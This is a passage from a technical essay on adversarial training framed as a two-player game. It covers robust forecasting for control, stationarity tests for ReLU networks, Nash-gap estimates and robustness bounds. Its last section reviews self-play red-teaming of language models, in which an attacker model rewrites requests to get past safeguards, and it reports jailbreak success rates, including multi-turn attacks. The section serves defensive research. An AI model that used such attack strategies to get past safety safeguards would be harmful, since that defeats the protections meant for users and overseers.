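A penalty on the size of the weights also adds curvature along the scaling directions, but it changes the game. Adding 0.01(u² + w²) to the one-unit loss raises the lowest eigenvalue from 0 to 0.04 and moves the best forecast from 1 to 0.99. The side effect could be larger for the adversary. The lane-change adversary outputs the altered history itself, so shrinking its weights pulls that history towards zero. If the network instead output the change to the history, the penalty would pull the altered history towards the original.

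### Tests that work at a kink

Training often ends very close to kinks. Yun and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on random data in 280 runs of 200,000 Adam steps each, and counted the pairs of a hidden unit and a data point that ended within 10⁻⁵ of a kink. The average run had about 7 such pairs with ten inputs, one hidden unit and 1,000 data points, and 1,058 with 1,000 inputs, ten hidden units and 10,000 data points.

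If M kinks meet at a point, they can split its surroundings into as many as 2^M regions, each with its own gradient and Hessian. The test that Yun and colleagues propose avoids visiting them all:

- It checks whether some weighted average of the surrounding gradients is zero, by solving one convex quadratic problem per hidden unit. A point with this property is Clarke stationary.
- It looks for a direction in which the loss starts to fall. The regions are cones, and it is enough to check their edges, of which there are only 2M.
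- Along directions where the loss is flat to first order, it checks the curvature, leaving out the scaling directions.

The test either finds a direction that lowers the loss, proves that the point is a local minimum, or shows only that the point meets the necessary conditions and may or may not be a minimum. The computation in the final step grows like p³ + L³2^L, where p is the number of weights and L is the number of kinks with a flat edge. L never exceeded 3 in the 280 runs, so the exponential term should seldom matter.

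The test must be run at a point exactly on the kinks, which training approaches but does not reach, and Yun and colleagues left a numerical version for future work. In the forecasting game, the test would work for the predictor only if the loss is pure forecast error. When the adversary is held fixed, the altered histories are ordinary data, and squared error is smooth and convex in the forecast, as the test requires. The control cost does not meet this requirement because it becomes flat once an action reaches its limit. The test would not work for the adversary because J is not guaranteed to be smooth or concave in the altered history.

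*Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) gives a test for points that are near a kink but not on it. An ordinary gradient test can fail at such points. For example, |x| has slope 1 at x = 0.001, so any sensible gradient tolerance would rule that point out, even though it is almost at the minimum. For each hidden unit, the paper's method finds the smallest change to the incoming weights that puts nearly borderline data points exactly on the kink and keeps the others on their current side of it. If the weights have to move further than a chosen radius δ, the test rejects the point. Otherwise, it runs an exact first-order test on the adjusted weights.

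When a point passes the test, the method has found a nearby point that satisfies the first-order condition to the stated accuracy. Tian and So also prove that a point within δ of an approximately stationary one will pass if δ is small enough and the data points on the kinks meet an easily checked condition. An engineer who does not know the right δ can start at 1 and keep halving it. The test covers only two-layer networks with a single output, so it would need to be extended for a network that forecasts 25 future steps. It also checks slopes but not curvature.

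### Why no fast test covers every network

Tian and So show that for some networks even the first-order test is intractable. A point is Fréchet stationary if the function does not start to fall in any direction. This is a stronger condition than Clarke stationarity. At its peak, −|x| falls in both directions, but the point is still Clarke stationary because the slopes 1 and −1 average to zero. Testing Fréchet stationarity is co-NP-hard for piecewise linear functions, even approximately. The proof translates logical formulas into functions, so a fast test would quickly decide whether a formula has no solution. The result extends to shallow convolutional networks with ReLU units and max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values.

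The difficulty is that the rules for combining slopes stop being exact at kinks. For example, x + |x| − |x| equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But a program that works out the possible slopes of each term at x = 0 and combines them gets every number from −1 to 3. This range includes zero, so the program would wrongly accept the point as stationary. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (Tian and So, 2025) characterises exactly when this calculation is correct for a difference of two convex piecewise linear functions, and proves that testing Clarke stationarity is NP-hard.

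Checking stationarity can be hard even when a network has few weights. Direct enumeration takes time that is a power of the length of the problem's description, with an exponent that grows in proportion to the number of variables. In *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, Ye (2026) proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in general, under an assumption about how hard it is to find groups of mutually connected nodes in a graph. This assumption is weaker than the once-standard Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Ye notes that OpenAI's refutation of that hypothesis in 2026 does not affect it.

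Smooth functions are hard too once curvature vanishes. Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 that verifying a local minimum is intractable in general, even for polynomials of degree four, as Tian and So recount. Consider

x⁴ − 2ax²y² + y⁴

at the point (0, 0). The gradient and the Hessian are zero for every a, but the point is a minimum only if a is at most 1. With a = 1.1, moving along x = y lowers the function by 0.2x⁴. Two variables are easy to check by hand. With many variables, an improving direction may exist only for one particular combination of them, and a single such direction refutes the minimum, whereas confirming it requires an argument about every combination.

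These are worst-case results and do not make every trained network hard to test. When the curvature is strict, we can check the conditions in polynomial time by computing eigenvalues. A ReLU network always has flat directions, but the ones due to scaling are known and harmless. The hard cases are networks with other flat directions or with many kinks.

### Training new opponents

An engineer can avoid derivatives by estimating the Nash gap, which measures how much the players could gain by changing their strategies individually. Researchers borrowed this measure from game theory for generative adversarial networks, whose two loss curves are a poor guide to progress. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed tracking it under the name duality gap. They report that it ranks models well and detects when training fails to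 converge or produces only a few kinds of output. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) points out that computing the gap exactly is NP-hard, because both halves of it require finding a global optimum of a non-convex function.

The estimate replaces those optima with trained networks. First freeze the predictor at θ₀, train several new adversaries against it from different starting weights, and keep the highest J. Then freeze the adversary at φ₀, train several new predictors, and keep the lowest J. Include the original φ₀ and θ₀ among the candidates, so that the estimate cannot be negative. It is

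Ĝ = max over k of J(θ₀, φₖ) − min over k of J(θₖ, φ₀).

Every φₖ is one possible adversary, so the first term of Ĝ cannot exceed the maximum over all adversaries. The second term cannot fall below the minimum over all predictors, so Ĝ is at most the true gap. A positive Ĝ therefore rules out a global equilibrium, but Ĝ = 0 may mean only that the new opponents were weak.

The false equilibrium (0.9, 0) at λ = 0.5 shows why the starting weights matter. An adversary that starts at v = 0 has zero gradient, so it never moves and finds no gain. If it starts at v = 0.1 and takes 50 gradient steps of size 0.1, it reaches v ≈ 2 and gains about 1.3.

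A pair can have a positive gap and still be a local equilibrium, because the better opponent may be far from the original. If a fresh search on each history beats the predictor, the predictor is fragile, but the pair may still be an equilibrium between networks of the chosen size, because there may be no network of that size that can reproduce the attack.

Retraining takes more computation than the original game but is a simpler problem. Five starts for each player, at 2,000 steps each, take 20,000 network updates, compared with 4,000 for 2,000 rounds of two-player training. But with one player frozen, training the other is an ordinary optimisation problem, and the two cannot cycle. To estimate the gap beyond the training sample, the engineer should pick the best opponents on one set of histories and measure their gains on another. If the gain has a standard deviation of 1 across 100 test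 cases, its mean has a standard error of 0.1, so a gap smaller than that could easily be chance.

Researchers who train game-playing agents use the same procedure and call the result exploitability. *NashPG* (2025) computes exploitability exactly for small games such as Kuhn and Leduc poker, and for larger games trains a new opponent against each frozen checkpoint. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) also trains new opponents against a frozen agent that plays Liar's Poker, one for each position in the bidding, and states that a better opponent might reveal higher exploitability.

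*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses the highest gain found by three opponents that learn by different methods as its estimate. Further training changed their results by less than 1%, and in every test the two weaker opponents found at least 94% of the strongest one's gain. This agreement makes a large underestimate less likely, but all three could still miss the same weakness. The equivalent for forecasting would be to train new attack networks with different optimisers and starting weights but the same architecture.

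### What would certify an equilibrium

Certifying that a pair (θ₀, φ₀) is close to a global equilibrium requires proving bounds that hold for every opponent. If no adversary can raise J above U against θ₀, and no predictor can bring J below ℓ against φ₀, then the Nash gap is at most U − ℓ. Methods that bound a predictor's worst-case error can supply U.

A weak ℓ follows from the signs of the terms in J. The forecast error cannot be negative, and neither can the extra control cost if the controller finds the best plan for the future it is given. J is therefore at least −λ_a times the average squared perturbation, whatever the predictor does. This bound leaves out the error caused by future noise that nobody can forecast. At the saddle point of the one-dimensional game with λ = 1, U is n and this ℓ is 0, so the certificate shows only that the gap is at most n, when the true gap is zero.

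The synthetic experiment would allow a better bound, because the researchers generated the series and could calculate the lowest average error that any predictor can achieve from the true history. The adversary computes the altered history from the true one, so the altered history contains no additional information about the future, and a predictor given only that history can't do better. If the predictor is linear and the loss is forecast error alone, least squares gives the exact minimum against a frozen adversary. No comparable general method exists for neural predictors, because their loss is non-convex and the method would have to find, or at least bound, its global minimum.

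Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis study games that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of a player's gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the most that player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The gradient is therefore enough to check the equilibrium conditions in those games, but they do not include this one. If the multiple is 0.1, a gradient of length 0.01 proves that a player can gain at most 0.001. This bound requires a proved value for the multiple.

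| Test | What it can refute | What it can prove | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data gradient norms | A local equilibrium, if a gradient is clearly nonzero | That the pair is approximately stationary | Smooth; ReLU away from kinks |
| Lanczos on each Hessian block | A local equilibrium, if a curvature clearly has the wrong sign | Nothing by itself | Twice differentiable at the point |
| All eigenvalues of each block | The same | A strict local equilibrium, if the gradients are zero and all signs are strict | Small and smooth; ReLU only after removing the scaling symmetry |
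| Edge and curvature test at exact kinks | A local minimum for one player, with a direction that improves on it | A local minimum for one player | One hidden layer of ReLU units, with a smooth convex loss |
| Rounding to nearby kinks | Closeness to a stationary point, only under extra conditions | That a nearby point is approximately stationary for one player | Two-layer ReLU with one output |
| Retraining each player against the other | A global equilibrium | Nothing by itself | Any |
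| Proved bounds U and ℓ | Nothing by itself | That the Nash gap is at most U − ℓ | Those for which someone can prove both bounds |

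## What does an equilibrium guarantee about robustness?

If training did reach a global equilibrium and someone could prove it, a bound on the predictor's loss would follow directly from the definition of equilibrium.

Write L(θ, φ) for the average loss before the penalty (the extra control cost plus the weighted forecast error) and D(φ) for the mean squared perturbation, so that J = L − λ_a D. At a global equilibrium (θ₀, φ₀) with value V, no adversary can raise J above V. Moving the penalty to the other side gives

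L(θ₀, φ) ≤ V + λ_a D(φ) for every φ.

The weight used in training to penalize the adversary's perturbations is also the rate at which the bound increases as perturbations grow. When the controller plans optimally, the extra control cost is never negative, so the forecast error alone is at most the bound divided by λ_f.

In the one-dimensional game with λ = 0.5, the bound is 0.31 + n + 0.5v², where n is the noise variance. The table compares this bound with the actual error of the equilibrium weight (5/9) and of the best weight on clean data (0.9). All entries omit n.

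| v | Effect on the history | Bound | Error at w = 5/9 | Error at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | erased | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| −0.5 | halved | 0.435 | 0.387 | 0.203 |
| 0 | unchanged | 0.31 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 1 | doubled | 0.81 | 0.045 | 0.81 |
| 2 | tripled | 2.31 | 0.588 | 3.24 |

The bound holds with equality at v = −1, and guaranteeing it adds 0.119 to the predictor's error on clean data. The weight 5/9 gives a higher error than 0.9 for every v between −1 and about 0.24, a range that includes every fault that weakens the signal without erasing it. But for perturbations larger than the history itself, of the two weights, only 5/9 keeps the error under the bound.

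An equilibrium predictor is also optimal for one particular size of perturbation. Let D₀ be the mean squared perturbation of the equilibrium adversary. Against any adversary with D no larger than D₀, the predictor's loss is at most V + λ_a D₀, which is its loss against φ₀. No predictor has a lower worst-case loss under this limit, because φ₀ is within the limit and every other predictor's loss against it is at least as high. In the example, D₀ is 1, a perturbation as large as the history. For |v| up to 0.2, a weight of 5/9 has a worst error of 0.208 + n, while a weight of 0.9 has a worst error of 0.032 + n. An engineer who sets λ_a too low therefore gets a predictor that guards against the wrong size of perturbation. Sinha and colleagues' certificate is more flexible, because its penalty can differ from the one used in training.

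Control engineers have long used the same inequality in H-infinity control, which a 1991 book by Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard treats as a zero-sum game. A disturbance pushes a system off target and a controller pushes back. The cost is the squared size of the errors minus γ² times the squared size of the disturbance, so γ² corresponds to λ_a. For a linear system that starts at rest, the value of this game is zero when γ is large enough, and the squared errors are then at most γ² times the squared disturbance. Below a critical γ, no controller can keep the cost finite.

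That guarantee is stronger than the one for forecasts. It has no constant V, and it holds for every disturbance of finite size, not just on average. Engineers can also compute the controller and its value by solving matrix equations. The one-dimensional forecasting game has no critical penalty, because the predictor can always shrink its weight towards zero and ignore the history. As λ falls towards zero, V rises towards 0.81 + n, the error of a predictor that ignores the history.

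### What a local equilibrium leaves out

At a local equilibrium, the bound covers only adversaries whose weights are within some small distance of φ₀, as *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* acknowledges in a remark on robustness. If J is concave in the adversary's weights, the bound extends to every adversary. (The remark prints the inequality backwards.) The game costs in the paper's experiments aren't concave, so the paper relies on its measurements instead.

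A local guarantee covers small changes to the adversary's weights, not small changes to the true history. In the one-dimensional game at λ = 0.5, adversaries near v = −1 almost erase the history, and the adversary that leaves it unchanged, v = 0, is far away. The guarantee may therefore not cover clean data.

A small change to the game shows how bad this can get. Let the history be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and give the predictor a second weight c, so that its forecast is ws′ − cs′³. When the adversary erases the history, the predictor reads zero and neither weight affects the cost. The pair w = 5/9, v = −1 is then a local equilibrium for any c. With c = 2, the adversary can't gain by moving v up to 0.05 in either direction, and the cost is 0.31 + n. On unaltered histories, the predictor's error is

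(0.9 − 5/9 + 2)² + n ≈ 5.5 + n.

Increasing c can make the clean error arbitrarily large without disturbing the local equilibrium. Training did not push c toward a sensible value because the adversary never produced a history in which c mattered.

A single attack's neighbourhood can also miss other attacks that are just as harmful. For image classifiers, Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show that searches starting from different points around the same image end at perturbations well apart from each other, with similar losses far above the clean loss. These distances are between perturbed images, not between the weights of attack networks, but they make it less plausible that resisting one adversary and its close neighbours means resisting all of them.

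### An adversary that the predictor can undo

A global equilibrium also limits the adversary. The following argument is not from the literature, and it assumes that the predictor can represent any function from histories to forecasts, that the adversary can leave every history unchanged, and that λ_a is positive.

Let R be the lowest average loss any predictor can reach on unaltered histories. Suppose a predictor f₀ and an adversary a₀ form a global equilibrium, and a₀ is invertible, so it never turns two different histories into the same one.

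1. The predictor can undo a₀ and then make the best clean forecast, which gives an average loss of R. It can't do better, since the altered history contains nothing that the true one lacks. Because f₀ is a best response to a₀, J(f₀, a₀) = R − λ_a D(a₀).
2. If the adversary left every history unchanged, it would pay no penalty, and the cost would be the clean loss of f₀, which is at least R.
3. At an equilibrium the adversary can't gain by this switch. So R ≤ R − λ_a D(a₀), which is possible only if D(a₀) = 0.

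An invertible adversary must therefore leave the history unchanged, except for histories with zero probability. Otherwise it would incur a penalty for changes that the predictor reverses. The clean loss of f₀ is then exactly R, so on histories that occur in clean data, f₀ performs exactly as well as an ideal predictor from ordinary training. Any extra robustness must come from its forecasts for histories that never occur in clean data, and ordinary training does not constrain those forecasts.

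The same steps cover an adversary that does destroy information. If R(a₀) is the lowest loss that any predictor can reach from the altered histories, then at an equilibrium

R(a₀) − R ≥ λ_a D(a₀).

At equilibrium, the information that the adversary destroys must raise the lowest possible error by at least the penalty for destroying it. Erasing the history in the one-dimensional game raises that error by 0.81 and takes a perturbation with a mean squared size of 1, so it can be an equilibrium strategy only if λ is at most 0.81, the threshold found earlier by algebra. Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium also fits this pattern, since their adversary shifts each non-robust feature until it carries no information about the label.

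The argument does not apply to limited predictors. For example, if λ = 1 and the predictor's weight is capped at 0.8, the global equilibrium is w = 0.8 and v ≈ −0.22, where the adversary shrinks every history by about 22%. Undoing this would require a weight of 1.16, which exceeds the cap. Weight decay and a fixed number of units restrict real networks in a similar way. Some perturbations can also be undone in theory but not in practice. To undo v = −0.999, the predictor needs a weight of 900, which would magnify any rounding error in the altered history 900 times.

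This suggests testing a trained pair whose adversary makes large changes by training a much larger predictor on the altered histories. If the larger predictor's loss on new altered histories falls to the clean level, the adversary has removed no information useful for prediction, and either the original predictor was too small to undo the changes or the pair was not at a global equilibrium.

The assumption that the adversary can leave the history unchanged may also fail. The lane-change adversary takes 80 numbers as input and outputs the whole altered history rather than the change to it. If its hidden layer has fewer than 80 units, it can't reproduce 80 independent numbers, so no setting of its weights leaves every history unchanged. Even a global equilibrium would then not guarantee anything about clean error. A network that outputs the change avoids the problem because it can output zero.

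### Faults outside the adversary's class

Researchers don't choose an attack network's architecture to match the ways sensors fail. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) identifies one mismatch in how attacks treat repeated measurements. A forecaster that reads the last 84 hourly measurements and makes a new forecast every hour uses each measurement 84 times. Attacks that perturb each history separately can give that measurement a different error each time, although the meter recorded only one value. When Su and colleagues allowed only one error per measurement, their attacks still degraded four recent forecasting models on three datasets, so the vulnerability doesn't depend on records that a meter could not produce.

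A guarantee against the worst perturbation of each history separately also covers perturbations that are consistent across histories, because requiring consistency only reduces the adversary's options. However, the predictor may lose accuracy by guarding against records that can't exist. A guarantee against an attack network may be too weak, because a small network may be unable to single out a few unusual histories, such as those from an afternoon when a meter jammed.

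Both sides of the saddle-point bound are averages, so the bound allows large changes to a few histories, as Sinha and colleagues' budget does. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who sees only recent data and must act as measurements arrive. On household electricity data, the attacker altered fewer than 10% of time steps and raised the prediction error by a factor of up to 2.42.

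That factor covers only the attacked steps. If the errors there would otherwise have been typical, multiplying them by 2.42 at a tenth of the steps raises the root-mean-square error of the whole record by about 22%. An operator watching the average would see a modest decline while one forecast in ten was badly wrong. The choice of steps may explain part of the factor. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe them as steps where the model is confident, but their rule picks steps with unusually wide prediction intervals, which normally mean that the forecast is uncertain even without an attack.

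### New conditions

An adversary that alters the history does not change how the true history and the future are related, but new conditions can. If the future in the one-dimensional game becomes 0.5s plus noise, instead of 0.9s plus noise, the weight 5/9 has an error of 0.003 + n on unaltered histories, and the weight 0.9 has an error of 0.16 + n. If the future becomes 1.2s plus noise, the errors are 0.415 + n and 0.09 + n. The saddle-point bound covers neither case. Training against the adversary shrinks the weight from 0.9 to 5/9, which reduces the error when the relationship weakens to 0.5s and increases it when the relationship strengthens to 1.2s.

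Direct evidence on such shifts is scarce. In the lane-change study, adversarial training beat training with random noise on both sets of shifted data, but the gain was larger on the synthetic series, where only the noise level changed. The best rule for forecasting such a process from its past does not depend on the noise level, so a predictor that had learned the rule would not have needed adversarial training to handle the change. The gain probably reflects how the networks extrapolate to larger values, or the harm that heavy noise did to the baseline.

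The lane changes are a more convincing test, although the drivers were volunteers in a simulator. *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* reports that both gains are statistically significant (p < 0.05, Wilcoxon signed-rank test). The Wilcoxon test compares two trained predictors case by case, so it doesn't show whether the gains would reappear if the researchers retrained both predictors from different starting weights.

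### Recorded histories and fresh ones

Even if conditions stay the same, an equilibrium on the training histories need not be one on fresh histories from the same source. Suppose an adversary rounds every measurement to one decimal place. This destroys information, but the 500 training histories may all remain distinct, in which case the rounding is invertible on the training set. A flexible enough predictor can then memorise the correct future for each history and reach a training loss near zero. It has no memorised answers for fresh histories, so the lost information can increase its error on them.

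Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, measured a gap of this sort on the CIFAR10 photographs. With standard adversarial training, the best checkpoint classified 46.7% of test images correctly under a ten-step attack, but by the end of training this had dropped to 39.9%. Robey and colleagues attribute this decline, known as robust overfitting, to the loss that the adversary maximises.

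### When the adversary maximises the wrong loss

A classifier's user cares about the error rate. The error on a single image is either 0 or 1, so it gives no useful gradient, and trainers replace it with a smooth surrogate. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. Training the classifier to lower it therefore limits the error, but an adversary can raise cross-entropy without raising the error at all.

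Robey and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-class example. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, and its cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The classifier is now wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71, so an adversary that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation, which leaves the classifier right.

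Their alternative gives the players different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The adversary maximises the margin between the highest wrong-class score and the correct-class score. This margin is positive exactly when the classifier errs. The adversary runs a separate search for each wrong class, nine per image on CIFAR10, and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The classifier then minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed images.

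This method largely removed robust overfitting. The table gives the accuracy of two networks of the same design on attacked test images. APGD is a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size.

| Training | Ten-step attack, best and final | APGD, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7%, 39.9% | 44.4%, 42.6% |
| Separate objectives | 45.7%, 45.4% | 44.3%, 44.1% |

The new method's final network was clearly better than the standard method's, but the standard method's best checkpoint was at least as robust. The new search also works well for testing robustness. On nine leading robust classifiers, its accuracy estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a much longer battery of attacks. An existing version of APGD that also targets chosen wrong classes matched or slightly beat it on all nine, so targeting particular classes may explain more of the search's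 success than the new formulation does.

If the adversary's search is exact, training against a surrogate loss can limit the error rate under attack, so Robey and colleagues go too far in arguing that it guarantees no improvement in robustness. When the predictor misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If no perturbation can raise the average cross-entropy above V, the error rate under every attack is at most V/0.69. This saddle-point bound can be very loose. Robey and colleagues' objection does discredit tests that attack cross-entropy and then count errors, since the errors found may be far fewer than an attacker could cause.

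Most forecasting studies don't use a surrogate loss. If the engineer wants a low squared error, the adversary maximises that same error, so the zero-sum game is the right one.

The same objection applies when squared error is a proxy for the actual harm. Suppose a car brakes needlessly whenever a forecast misses by more than a metre at any of ten future steps. A perturbation that causes a miss of 0.9 metres at every step has a total squared error of 8.1 but never triggers the brakes. One that causes a miss of 2 metres at a single step and none elsewhere has a total of 4 but triggers them. An adversary that maximises squared error would choose the first perturbation. The control cost in J is meant to prevent this, but it does so only if it reflects the harm the engineer fears.

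### Safe replies at an equilibrium

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar guarantee for language models, where the history is the conversation so far and the adversary writes the user's messages. Its method, Self-RedTeam, trains a single model in two roles. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the safeguards, and the defender replies. A reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1, and a score of zero or more counts as safe. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's reply to any prompt is safe.

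The theorem assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. A defender could therefore score zero by refusing everything, so the value of the game is at least zero. At an equilibrium, no prompt can push the defender's average score below that value. The same argument caps the predictor's error at 0.81 + n in the one-dimensional game, because the predictor could forecast zero whatever the history.

This guarantee applies to the average score of the defender's possible replies. If 60% of its replies to some prompt score 1 and 40% score −1, the average is 0.2 and the condition holds. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *MAGIC* and use a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They prove that every reply the defender might give is then safe, assuming that a refusal or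 other safe reply scoring at least zero is always available.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, because an optimal reply must score at least as high as a refusal the defender could have given instead. An ordinary language model also can't satisfy it, because the model gives nearly every possible next word some small probability. Some unsafe reply therefore always remains possible unless the software cuts off unlikely words.

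In both theorems, "safe" means only that the reward is at least zero. The training reward adds a term for harmlessness to one for refusing the right requests. If the two have equal weight, a harmful answer to an innocent request scores zero and counts as safe, so the harmlessness term needs more weight. Both methods also reward the attacker for things like correct formatting, so the full game is not quite zero-sum. In Self-RedTeam, the players share model parameters, so neither can change its strategy alone, although the definition of an equilibrium assumes that each can.

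In experiments, training makes models much more robust, but still well short of what the theorems guarantee. The table gives the success rates of automated attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after training. The two groups used different judges and attack settings, so their figures are not comparable.

| Training method | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% |
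| Self-RedTeam | AutoDAN | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | X-Teaming (several turns) | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| MAGIC | PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| MAGIC | AutoDAN | 47.8% | 24.4% |
| MAGIC | AutoDAN-turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| MAGIC | X-Teaming (several turns) | 94.9% | 85.4% |

If these judges agree with the reward models from training, every successful attack is evidence that the defender is not at the equilibrium that the theorems describe. Wen and colleagues conclude that their game gradually reached an equilibrium, because progress became harder for attackers as training continued. But that evidence comes from attackers and defenders in the same training run, and AutoDAN-turbo, an attack from outside the run, still succeeded more than half the time.

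The multi-turn attacks succeed most often, and the theorems are furthest from covering them because both theorems describe only one prompt and one reply. In a longer conversation, an attacker can learn from each reply before writing the next message, and a series of individually safe replies may add up to something harmful.

The evidence is also mixed on whether the attacker needs to keep learning. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks, using the 14-billion-parameter model. Adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after training on the fixed attacks. Wen and colleagues found the reverse on the smaller model, where attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time with an attacker that kept learning and 12.7% with a frozen one. But the attacker that kept learning produced a more helpful defender,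 which answered 94.5% of harmless requests in another test, compared with 81.2% for the defender trained against the frozen attacker.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) drops the zero-sum requirement. The attacker and defender are separate models with their own reward functions, and a penalty keeps each close to its starting point. This lets the designers reward the attacker for whatever best exposes weaknesses, much as Robey and colleagues do with images. However, the saddle-point bound no longer follows, because when the rewards are not opposites, an attacker that can't increase its own reward may still have prompts that would make the defender's reply far worse.
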